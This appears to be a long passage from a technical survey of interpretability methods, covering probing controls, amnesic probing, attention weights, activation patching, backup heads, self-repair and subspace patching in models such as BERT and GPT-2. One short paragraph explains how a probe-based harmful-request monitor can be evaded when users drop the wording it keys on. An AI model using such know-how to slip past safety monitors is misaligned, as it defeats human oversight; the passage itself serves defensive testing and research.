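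p = (1 + number of such copies) / (B + 1).

If training made no difference to the score, p would be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 copies are enough for a single test at the 0.05 threshold. Testing all 12 layers of BERT gives more chances for a false positive, as in the salmon study. A simple correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/12, which requires at least 239 copies to reach.

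The paper reports three tests, each comparing probes on a trained model with probes on 100 random networks. Probes for sentiment beat random guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random networks at any layer. At the usual threshold, this means at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one. Probes for parts of speech significantly outperformed those on the random networks only in the middle layers. In a small Pythia model, probes for the latitude and longitude of named places clearly beat those on the random networks in the final layers.

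For the test on places, the random copies kept the trained word vectors, which alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Adding random layers reduced this to about 38%. The comparison therefore shows what the trained layers add to the word vectors. Randomising a single layer instead shows whether that layer matters for the result, and shuffling the labels shows whether the probe can succeed without any real link between activations and labels.

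A result that passes the test is unlikely to come from the network's design and input alone. It may still have nothing to do with the model's behaviour, since training can produce information that later layers don't use. Failing the test doesn't show that the information is unused. A trained BERT may well rely on the word "awful", even though a random network also passes that word on. The test also can't distinguish between explanations that fit equally well. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

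### Removing the property

A researcher can test whether a model uses a property by removing it from the model's activations and seeing what changes. Elazar and colleagues introduced this method, *amnesic probing*, in 2020. They trained a linear probe to predict the property from BERT's final activations, deleted the directions the probe used, and trained another on what remained, repeating this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how accurately BERT predicted words, compared with 94% before the deletions. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

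| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name, if any | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 94% | 94% |

The probe easily found where phrases start, but deleting this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Deleting information about parts of speech clearly hurt it, as did deleting information about grammatical relations. The result for grammatical relations is weaker evidence that BERT uses the information, because the method deleted 738 of the model's 768 dimensions, and deleting the same number at random did almost as much damage.

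In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, deleting information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by 0.3. BERT may also have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between a probe's accuracy and the drop in BERT's accuracy when the property was removed, but six properties are too few to detect any but a very strong correlation.

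An intervention meant to remove a property can leave some of it behind or damage other properties. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) measures both failures with separate probes not used in the intervention. *Completeness* is how fully the intervention changes the target property, and *selectivity* is how well it preserves other properties. *Reliability* is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

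They tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb must agree with "boy" and not with "keys". Some methods removed the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, while others switched it to the opposite value. These are four of the six methods at their most reliable settings in the final layer:

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
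|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, linear (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Switch, nonlinear (FGSM) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Remove, linear (INLP) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Remove, linear (RLACE) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Elazar and colleagues used INLP. Making any of the methods stronger eventually made it less selective, and none was reliable in every layer.

Canby and colleagues suggest that removal scores badly because no sentence produces the state it is meant to create. Switching "boy" to plural corresponds to writing "boys", but English has no noun that is neither singular nor plural. The probes that check the result were not trained on such activations and may classify them wrongly. Even a perfect score would only show that these probes can no longer detect the property, and the model's later layers might still be able to. To test whether a model uses a property, it therefore seems better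 to switch the property than to remove it, and to check what else changed.

### Attention weights

Attention weights may not show what a model uses, even though they look like a direct record of it. Jain and Wallace argued that they don't faithfully explain a model's predictions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that they can still be informative.

An attention head multiplies each token's attention weight by a transformed vector for that token, so the weight is only part of what determines the token's contribution. A token with a weight of 0.5 and a transformed value of 0.2 adds 0.1 to the result, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 3 adds 0.3.

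The inserted-message experiment in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* shows how far attention and behaviour can diverge. Qwen3.5-4B had to complete 50 tasks with a tool that never worked. After repeated failures it received one of five messages or none, and the researchers recorded how often it gave up.

| Message | Share of attention | Gave up |
|---|---|---|
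| None | – | 8% |
| Technical, impersonal | 25% | 8% |
| Technical, first person | 30% | 12% |
| Relational, first person | 43% | 36% |
| Relational, impersonal | 47% | 14% |
| Relational, first person, words scrambled | 55% | 8% |

The scrambled message got more attention than the effective one, although both contain the same words. The researchers think attention increased with how surprising the words were.

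The experiment measured attention in only one of the model's 32 layers and averaged it over the heads. Only attention moves information between positions, so the effective message must have reached later tokens that way, and a particular head in another layer may have carried it. The result counts against using average attention as a measure of influence, but not against studying what individual heads do.

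Emotion probes were also a poor guide to the model's behaviour in this experiment. Seven of the eight gave similar readings after the impersonal relational message and the effective message, although the model gave up far less often after the impersonal one. The researchers had trained the probes on short stories, where the probes were 99% accurate. The probes were not reacting only to vocabulary, because their readings after the scrambled message stayed close to those after the technical messages. They seem to have detected something about the content of the relational messages, but that information was not enough to change the model's behaviour.

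### What association is good for

A probe used only for prediction doesn't need to find a cause. A company can flag harmful requests with a probe that reads *b* in the example above, as long as harmful requests keep mentioning weapons. If users learn to leave the weapon out, the probe will miss every such request, even though *a* still identifies them. A monitor therefore needs regular testing on new kinds of input, especially when people have a reason to evade it.

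Failing to decode a property can also be evidence that a model doesn't use it, but it isn't proof, because a simple probe can miss information in a complicated form and a probe with little training data can miss even simple patterns. Elazar and colleagues overstate this evidence when they say that a model can't use information that a probe can't find. In Okamoto and Sarti's study, patches had their largest effects in layers where expertise was barely decodable.

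Probes also take little compute, which makes them useful for choosing what to test. Zhang and colleagues recommend them for tracking a property across layers and for ranking many components before running experiments that take more compute. The features that Tiwari and colleagues picked by the probe's weights alone flipped about six times as many answers as randomly chosen ones, so even a crude ranking can save work. But in Okamoto and Sarti's study, testing only layer 8, where the probe was most accurate, would have shown almost no effect, so it is safer to include some layers where the probe does badly.

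## What activation patching measures when components interact

Researchers usually patch components one at a time and rank them by how much the output changes. The ranking can depend heavily on which of the two runs receives the patch.

### Noising and denoising

In activation patching, the *clean* run is the one in which the model shows the behaviour of interest. The *corrupted* run uses a similar prompt that changes or removes something the behaviour depends on. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome", and a corrupted prompt, "The Louvre is in". Patching between these runs can only find components that respond differently to the two landmarks. To find components that track the prompt's language, a researcher would need a different corrupted prompt, such as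 an Italian translation of the clean one.

*Noising* copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks, while *denoising* copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether an activation is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, labels the two options the same way and uses noising by default, as most researchers do. Ablation resembles noising because it also starts from the clean run and removes something.

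Suppose two heads are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run, and the output is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise. In an OR circuit, either head is enough for a correct answer, while in an AND circuit the model needs both.

| | OR circuit | AND circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run, both heads on | 1 | 1 |
| One head on, one off | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted run, both heads off | 0 | 0 |
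| Effect of noising one head | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Effect of denoising one head | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

A researcher who only noises will conclude that neither head in the OR circuit matters, and one who only denoises will conclude the same about the AND circuit.

A component can be sufficient to restore the answer under denoising and still depend on earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, denoising the neuron restores the answer but denoising the head doesn't, because "Peace" is still missing. The neuron's clean activation already reflects what the head copied. So the experiment shows that the later layers can produce the answer from that activation,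 but not that the model can do without the head.

### The interaction term

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out exactly how the two effects are related. Write *a* for the clean prompt, *a′* for the corrupted one and M for the component. Y(a, M(a′)) is the output when the model reads the clean prompt but M has its corrupted value. Then

denoising effect (PIE) = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

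noising effect (NIE) = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

PIE stands for *pure indirect effect* and NIE for *natural indirect effect*. Both are called indirect because they concern the part of the prompt's influence that passes through M. Subtracting the first from the second gives the *interaction*:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

and therefore

NIE = PIE + INT.

In the OR circuit, INT is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so the noising effect is 1 − 1 = 0. In the AND circuit, INT is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, so the noising effect is 0 + 1 = 1. If the output were the sum of the heads, giving 2 with both on and 1 with one on, INT would be 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, and noising and denoising would have equal effects.

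The formula is arithmetic on four runs and needs no assumptions about the model. INT measures how much the component's effect changes when everything else goes from its corrupted state to its clean one. Researchers who report only the noising effect include INT in it without knowing its size or sign. The names can also cause confusion, because Pearl's original "natural indirect effect" (2001) is the quantity Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect.

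The interaction also depends on how the researcher measures the output. Suppose each of two heads adds 2 to the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. The difference is 0 with neither head, 2 with one and 4 with both, so there is no interaction. If these are the only two possible answers, the probability of the right one is 0.50 with neither head, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both. Denoising one head raises the probability by 0.38, noising it lowers the probability by 0.10, and the interaction is −0.28. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer logit differences, partly because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

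### A path around every component

A component's effect can depend on the rest of the model because of the residual stream. Each component adds its output to the stream and leaves the existing contents unchanged. When the component is an attention head, the other heads in its layer also add their outputs independently of it. Later layers therefore receive the sum of the patched output and everything that bypassed the patch. The information that bypasses the patch is clean in a noising experiment and corrupted in a denoising experiment. Every transformer component is bypassed in this way, so patching a different one doesn't avoid the problem.

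How much this matters depends on what the later layers do with the sum. Suppose the component and its bypass each contribute 1 to a number z in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the later layers compute z². The output is 4 in the clean run, 1 in each patched run and 0 in the corrupted run, so the interaction, INT, is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. If the component instead contributes 2 in the clean run, INT is 4, and if the bypass does too, INT is 8.

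If the later layers compute 3z + 5 instead, the original four outputs are 11, 8, 8 and 5, and INT is zero. This function is *affine*, meaning that it is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Changing one input of an affine function has the same effect whatever the other inputs are, so noising and denoising must agree.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version:

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · K

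Here δ_M is the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, δ_B is the same difference for its bypass, and K is the greatest curvature of the later layers' response in the region between the four runs. Real transformers have curvature because the attention softmax, the neurons and the normalising steps are nonlinear. When the researchers moved the patched activations of six GPT-2 heads gradually from their clean to their corrupted values, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

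### How far the rankings disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. They noised and denoised every attention head in several models, then compared the two rankings of the heads using the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

One of their tasks comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). For example, the model reads that Mary and John went to the store, and must complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object and the only name that has occurred just once. In another task, the model must give a plausible end date for an event that began in a given year.

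| Task | Change in the corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word switches between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | The names are swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| End date | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
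| End date | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The researchers explain the pattern by how similar the clean and corrupted prompts are. That fits the first three rows, but similar wording doesn't guarantee that the rankings agree. The end-date prompts differ in only two digits, and their rankings agree no better than those for prompts with entirely different names. The bound depends on the distances between activations and the curvature of later layers, and a researcher can't determine either by reading the prompts.

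A rank correlation also gives heads with near-zero effects the same weight as heads with large effects, although the order of the near-zero heads means little. The low correlations may therefore exaggerate the disagreement about the important heads, though some of the most important heads in the indirect-object task do change rank.

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on Tracr models, which are small transformers whose weights are compiled from a known program. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction anywhere in 99 of 129 such models. Tracr keeps each program variable in its own set of directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so a calculation rarely depends on both a component and its bypass. A method that ignores interactions could therefore do well on these models and still miss important components in a trained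 one.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads that finds the indirect object. Some of the heads detect that "John" has already occurred. Others, the *S-inhibition heads*, use this to steer attention away from "John". Three *name movers* then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

When they then ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference between the two names fell by only 5%, because other heads now copied the name. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the largest direct effects and called them *backup name movers*. They suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, which encourages spare capacity. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation between layers in models trained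 without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it.

The backups make name movers look unimportant in a noising experiment. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effect of every head in the circuit over 1,000 prompt pairs, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, and effects are in units of logit difference.

| Head | Role | Denoising | Interaction | Noising | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
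|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L5H5 | Detects the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |

L9H9 has by far the largest denoising effect, but the model's performance drops little when only L9H9's output is corrupted. Noising L9H6 improves performance, so that head ranks near the bottom even though it copies the right name.

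L5H5 shows the opposite pattern. It signals that a name has been repeated, which is useful only if later heads receive the other information they need. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name, so restoring only this head has almost no effect. Nine heads in the circuit help detect the repetition. All nine rank in the top 26 by noising, but only L5H5 does by denoising. Each measure therefore misses some heads that the other finds.

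### Self-repair in ordinary text

Backup heads are one form of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for it outside specially written sentences. They took single heads in several models and replaced their outputs with outputs from unrelated text. For each head they compared the change in the logit of the correct next token with the change in the head's *direct effect*, the amount that the head's own output adds to that logit:

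self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied a lot from token to token, sometimes more than making up for the loss. Two of the mechanisms behind it don't involve a spare component.

The normalising step before the output is one source of compensation when a head is removed. It divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's contribution often shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that is left. By a rough estimate, this side effect of the arithmetic offsets around 30% of the head's direct effect.

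The other mechanism involves neurons that partly cancel the output of earlier components. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3 rather than 1. The neuron has only stopped cancelling the head's output, but it appears to have repaired 0.7 of the damage.

Such cancelling also seems to be common without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers tended to write to the residual stream in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When the strength of one layer's contribution was changed, the next layer adjusted its correction. GPT-2, the source of the best-studied circuit, doesn't show this pattern, although many newer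 models do.

Partial self-repair may do limited harm when the goal is to find circuits. Rushing and Nanda note that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so a component can lose much of its measured effect and still stand out. Components near the threshold for inclusion in the circuit are more likely to be misclassified. Self-repair can also be nearly complete on a narrow set of prompts, as it was when Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers.

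### Causes that single ablations miss

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces these difficulties to the definition of causation the experiments rely on. On an account associated with the philosopher David Lewis, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. Researchers apply this test when they ablate one component and check whether the output changes.

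The test fails when an effect has several sufficient causes, which philosophers call *overdetermination*. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both hit it at the same moment, the bottle would still have broken if either rock had missed, so by the test neither rock broke it. The OR circuit has the same structure. So do two neurons that can each push a third close to its maximum, because removing either one alone makes little difference.

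Backup heads are closer to *preemption*, in which Suzy's rock hits the bottle first and Billy's would have hit it if hers had missed. Mueller argues that ablation finds the first cause, and that removing this cause reveals the backup. This works only if the backup compensates incompletely, as it usually does in language models. If the backup is perfect, the bottle breaks without Suzy's rock too, so ablation misses the first cause. With true overdetermination, a researcher has no obvious place to start looking.

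In 2024, Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components contribute to an effect, their contributions often add up, and each then has a measurable effect of its own. Mueller still rejects the reply that a quick search justifies missing a few components, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. The missed components would then not be a random sample, and the resulting account of the model would be biased.

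*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats overdetermination as the main reason causal methods fail to single out one explanation. If two pathways can each produce the behaviour, a circuit containing either one alone reproduces it. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help when the two circuits are the same size.

### Chains of dependence

Mueller's second argument is that dependence is not transitive. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

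Suppose component B in a network copies the value of component A, and the output is B − A. Changing A changes B, and changing B alone changes the output, but changing A and letting B respond leaves the output at zero. A circuit diagram with arrows from A to B and from B to the output therefore doesn't establish that A affects the output. That conclusion is safer when all of A's influence has to pass through B and changing A can give B any of its possible values. The whole residual stream can form such a bottleneck, but individual heads and neurons rarely do.

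Researchers could respond by keeping only components that change the output when patched, but they would then lose part of the explanation. An earlier study examined how Pythia 70M, a small open model, continues a numbered list from 3 to 4. It found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next number, but no earlier features leading into it. Mueller repeated the analysis with that feature's activation as the outcome and found a chain of earlier features. The first respond to particular numbers, the next to lists of numbers, and the last to increasing sequences.

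A graph that includes every local dependence soon becomes too large to read. Mueller's search also found features for numbers inside citations, which probably reflect the sampled texts more than how the model counts. Testing on more varied texts would help filter these out.

### Testing components together

The remedy that takes the least compute is to patch in both directions, which only doubles the number of patched runs. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the two results to sort connections within a circuit. They classify a connection as part of an AND gate if only noising finds it, as part of an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and as part of an "adder", whose inputs sum, if both methods find it. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths for different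 functions that the model needed at the same time.

Chen and colleagues assume for simplicity that each gate feeds directly into the output, but the method can miss components when gates are combined. Suppose the model needs at least one of heads A and B and at least one of heads C and D. Noising A changes nothing because B is still on, and denoising A changes nothing because C and D are still off. A's noising effect, denoising effect and interaction are all zero, even though A helps produce the answer. Noising A and B together reveals their role.

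When researchers noise two components together, the result includes a further term, the *cross-interaction* (xINT):

joint effect = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

In the simple OR circuit, noising either head alone has no effect and noising both lowers the output by 1, so xINT is +1. In the AND circuit, noising either head alone lowers the output by 1 and so does noising both, so xINT is −1. INT has the opposite signs because it measures how a head's effect changes when the rest of the model is restored, while xINT measures how it changes when another head is removed.

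The same formula applies to groups. In the indirect-object task, noising the circuit's 26 heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, and noising the 118 heads outside it lowers it by 1.44. Noising all 144 lowers it by only 3.68, so the cross-interaction is about −2.5. The heads outside the circuit help the model while the circuit works but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is noised, a reversal that can't be predicted from any list of individual effects.

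There are too many combinations of heads to test them all. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets of all sizes. Even the 26 heads in the circuit have 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues had to sample when they tested whether their circuit was complete. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. The two behaved similarly when the heads were chosen at random or by role. But a search that picked heads one by one to make the gap between them as large as possible found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the full model's original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete.

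Testing groups of heads with the same role is much more manageable, since seven groups have only 128 combinations. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads this way, but they already had a good idea of what each group did. When researchers don't know the roles, they can ablate the components found so far and search again, which works best for finding backups.

Choosing very similar prompts can shrink the interaction, but it can also hide part of the mechanism. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the indirect-object prompts by swapping the names, noising and denoising largely agreed. But noising left all four *induction heads*, including L5H5, out of the top 26, probably because one name is still repeated after the swap, so heads that detect repetition behave similarly on both prompts.

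### What the interaction reveals

Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow epidemiologists who study interactions for their own sake, and don't think researchers should try to eliminate them. In one study of patients with stomach complaints, drinking alcohol appeared to raise the risk of a bacterial infection in younger adults and lower it in older ones. An average over all ages would have hidden both findings. In a language model, a large interaction likewise indicates that a component's effect depends on the prompt or on the state of other components, and that a ranking of single components may have missed part of the mechanism.

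They also argue that the sign of the interaction indicates something about a component's role. In the indirect-object circuit, name movers and most of their backups have negative interactions, while the heads that detect repetition have positive ones. But the sign alone is ambiguous, because GPT-2's two *negative name movers*, which lower the score of the right name, also have positive interactions. Noising an S-inhibition head makes the repetition detectors matter less, as in an AND circuit. It also makes the negative name movers lower the right name's score by less, which fits neither toy circuit.

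The backup heads also show that a head's overall interaction isn't enough to identify its partner. L10H10's interaction is clearly negative, which suggests that it duplicates the name movers' work, but noising them leaves its effect almost unchanged. L10H2's interaction is much smaller, at −0.07, yet its noising effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are noised too. These results don't necessarily contradict those of Wang and colleagues, who chose the backups by their direct effects and ablated the name movers by setting them to an average.

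The researchers could interpret these numbers because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what most of the heads do. In a model whose functions are spread over many components, an interaction may mix several relationships, and its sign may mean little. The denoising effects of 22 of the 26 heads varied between prompts by more than their average size, so averages can also mislead. For now, a large interaction is more useful for deciding which components to test together than for identifying what they do.

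## Interventions that push a model outside its normal states

An *off-distribution state* is an activation or text that the model would not produce or encounter in ordinary use. Patching can create one because it combines parts of two ordinary runs, and perhaps no prompt would produce that combination. A researcher can also create one by editing reasoning text by hand.

Researchers usually intervene on a model to learn how it normally works. They assume, but seldom state, that they can infer this from how the model responds to an altered state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, point out that researchers often leave this assumption untested, even though some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

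### Ordinary parts in an unusual combination

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and ordinary activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. One ordinary activation lies at (r, 0) and another at (0, r), both on the edge. A researcher who takes the first number from one and the second from the other gets (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r.

Each number is ordinary on its own, but the pair lies well outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates can leave the ordinary region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. No other shape allows every value of one coordinate to occur with every value of the others.

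They also found that three common methods shift activations more than natural variation would explain: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and swapping part of an activation along learned directions. They stress that a shift doesn't in itself make a result wrong.

### Patching along a learned direction

Models often seem to store a concept as a direction in the activations, spread over many neurons, so researchers may want to patch only that direction. This is called *subspace patching*. If h_A and h_B are the activations on two prompts and v is a direction of length 1, patching from A into B gives

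h_B + (p_A − p_B) v,

where p_A and p_B are the components of the two activations along v. Everything perpendicular to v stays as it was in B.

*Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, finds the direction by training. The researcher writes down a simple causal model of the task, with variables such as which of two names comes first. For any pair of prompts, the causal model predicts the answer to one prompt if one variable took its value from the other. DAS then keeps the language model's weights fixed and adjusts v until patching along it makes the predicted answers as probable as possible. It can also learn several directions at once. The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of new patches that produce the predicted answer. Neither the training nor the score depends on how the language model arrives at that answer.

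### How a patch can create a pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show how patching can go wrong in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Suppose the first number in an activation is +1 for prompts with some attribute and −1 for the rest, but no later layer uses it. The second number is 0 on every prompt, but changing it would affect later layers. Patching either number alone has no effect on the output, because the first is unused and the second is replaced with the same value.

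Now patch from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) along the diagonal, v = (0.707, 0.707). The components along v are 0.707 and −0.707, which differ by 1.414, so the result is

(−1, 0) + 1.414 × (0.707, 0.707) = (0, 1).

The second coordinate is now 1, which never happens in ordinary use, and the output flips. Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate *causally disconnected* and the second *dormant*. The value along the diagonal differs between the prompts because of the disconnected coordinate, and changing it affects the output because of the dormant one.

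Their toy network also has a third coordinate, which carries the attribute and which the network uses. The output is twice the second coordinate plus the third. For a prompt without the attribute, the activation is (−1, 0, −1) and the output is −1. The diagonal patch changes the activation to (0, 1, −1) and the output to 2 − 1 = 1, the same output as patching the third coordinate. Patching the first two coordinates together gives (1, 0, −1), and the output stays at −1. So patching one direction within a component can change the output even when patching the whole component does not.

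Something similar happens in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers in layers 9 and 10 use this signal. The feed-forward block in layer 8 lies between them, but Wang and colleagues had found it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for name order in this block, and another in the residual stream just after it. They measured how much of the logit difference between the right and wrong names each patch removed. If a patch removes more than 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.

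| What the patch replaced | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

The disconnected part is large because the feed-forward block turns 3,072 neuron values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions can't affect the block's output. Most of the effect in this block depended on the disconnected part, and patching the whole block slightly helped the model. The residual stream has no such dimensions, so the researchers instead removed the part that the name movers ignore. All three patches worked in the residual stream.

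DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect when the researchers gave the block random weights. The effect therefore seems to depend on the block's position rather than anything it has learned. They expect such directions in most feed-forward blocks that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. They advise running DAS on the residual stream, since nothing at that token position can bypass it, and checking how a patch produces its effect.

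### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard such cases as facts about how networks work. They argue that ordinary activations vary partly in directions that the next layer ignores, so even a good direction can have a disconnected part.

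They support this with the toy network, whose output responds only to movement along (0, 2, 1). The third coordinate, which the network uses, points partly in other directions. When Wu and colleagues remove that part, the patch keeps only 20% of its effect, so the test wrongly rejects the third coordinate, while the diagonal keeps 40%. These percentages assume that the direction isn't rescaled after the removal. If it is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, both patches keep their full effect, because both directions then point along (0, 2, 1). Either way, the test can't identify the right direction in this network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the block has 768 outputs and the two learned directions gave very different results.

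Wu and colleagues also think the GPT-2 evidence is weak. Patching the direction in the feed-forward block produced the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as DAS failing to find anything. They add that percentage changes in the logit difference can mislead, since a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a drop of about 50%. But GPT-2 usually starts with odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name, and removing 47% of that logit difference leaves odds of about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that several heads normally share this job, so three components with effects of that size would together change the answer.

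A second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, is easier to criticise. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction may simply make the model give the other prompt's answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones, as in the GPT-2 experiment on names.

Makelov and colleagues concede that the toy network can't show which direction is real, because in rotated coordinates the diagonal looks like the direction the network uses. They also acknowledge that the layer-8 block could contain two real signals that cancel out, but they find this unlikely because the same coincidence would have to occur in block after block.

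The two groups largely agree on the data. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, interchange accuracy was 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward block. Patching the learned direction in the block does change the output, but the results for the whole block and for random weights are good evidence that GPT-2 doesn't normally use this direction to pass on the order of the names.

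### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call any departure from ordinary activations *divergence*. It is often harmless, for instance when the next layer's weights cancel it out or when later layers depend only on a number's sign and the sign stays the same. It is *pernicious* when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs, or when it changes behaviour in contexts the researcher didn't test.

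In one example, a network adds up three hidden units and answers A if the total is positive and B otherwise. It has two ordinary activations for A and two for B. To turn B into A, the researcher adds the difference between the two class averages.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
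| B, first case, plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches produce the answer A, but the first does so through unit 3, which is never active on ordinary inputs. A researcher who looked only at the answers would count both patches as successes.

To confirm that divergence is responsible, Grant and colleagues move the patched activation to the nearest point between the two A activations, and the total falls to zero. This check isn't decisive, because the second patch would also fail it, even though that patch didn't use unit 3 at all. The nearest point is the average of the two A activations, and the network outputs B for that average too.

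An extended version of the example shows a *dormant behavioural change*, one that appears only in some contexts. A further input from the context can make the network give a third answer, C. When this input is 0.8, the first patch makes the network answer C, which it never does at that value without the patch. When the input is 0.5, the patched network answers A, so a researcher who tests only that value sees nothing wrong. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing the intervention in varied contexts and reporting how far it moves the activations.

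Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. A change that the next layer's weights cancel out doesn't affect claims about that layer's output, but it can mislead someone studying the individual weights, since their inputs are still different. A researcher might also make such a change deliberately, to confirm that it doesn't affect the output.

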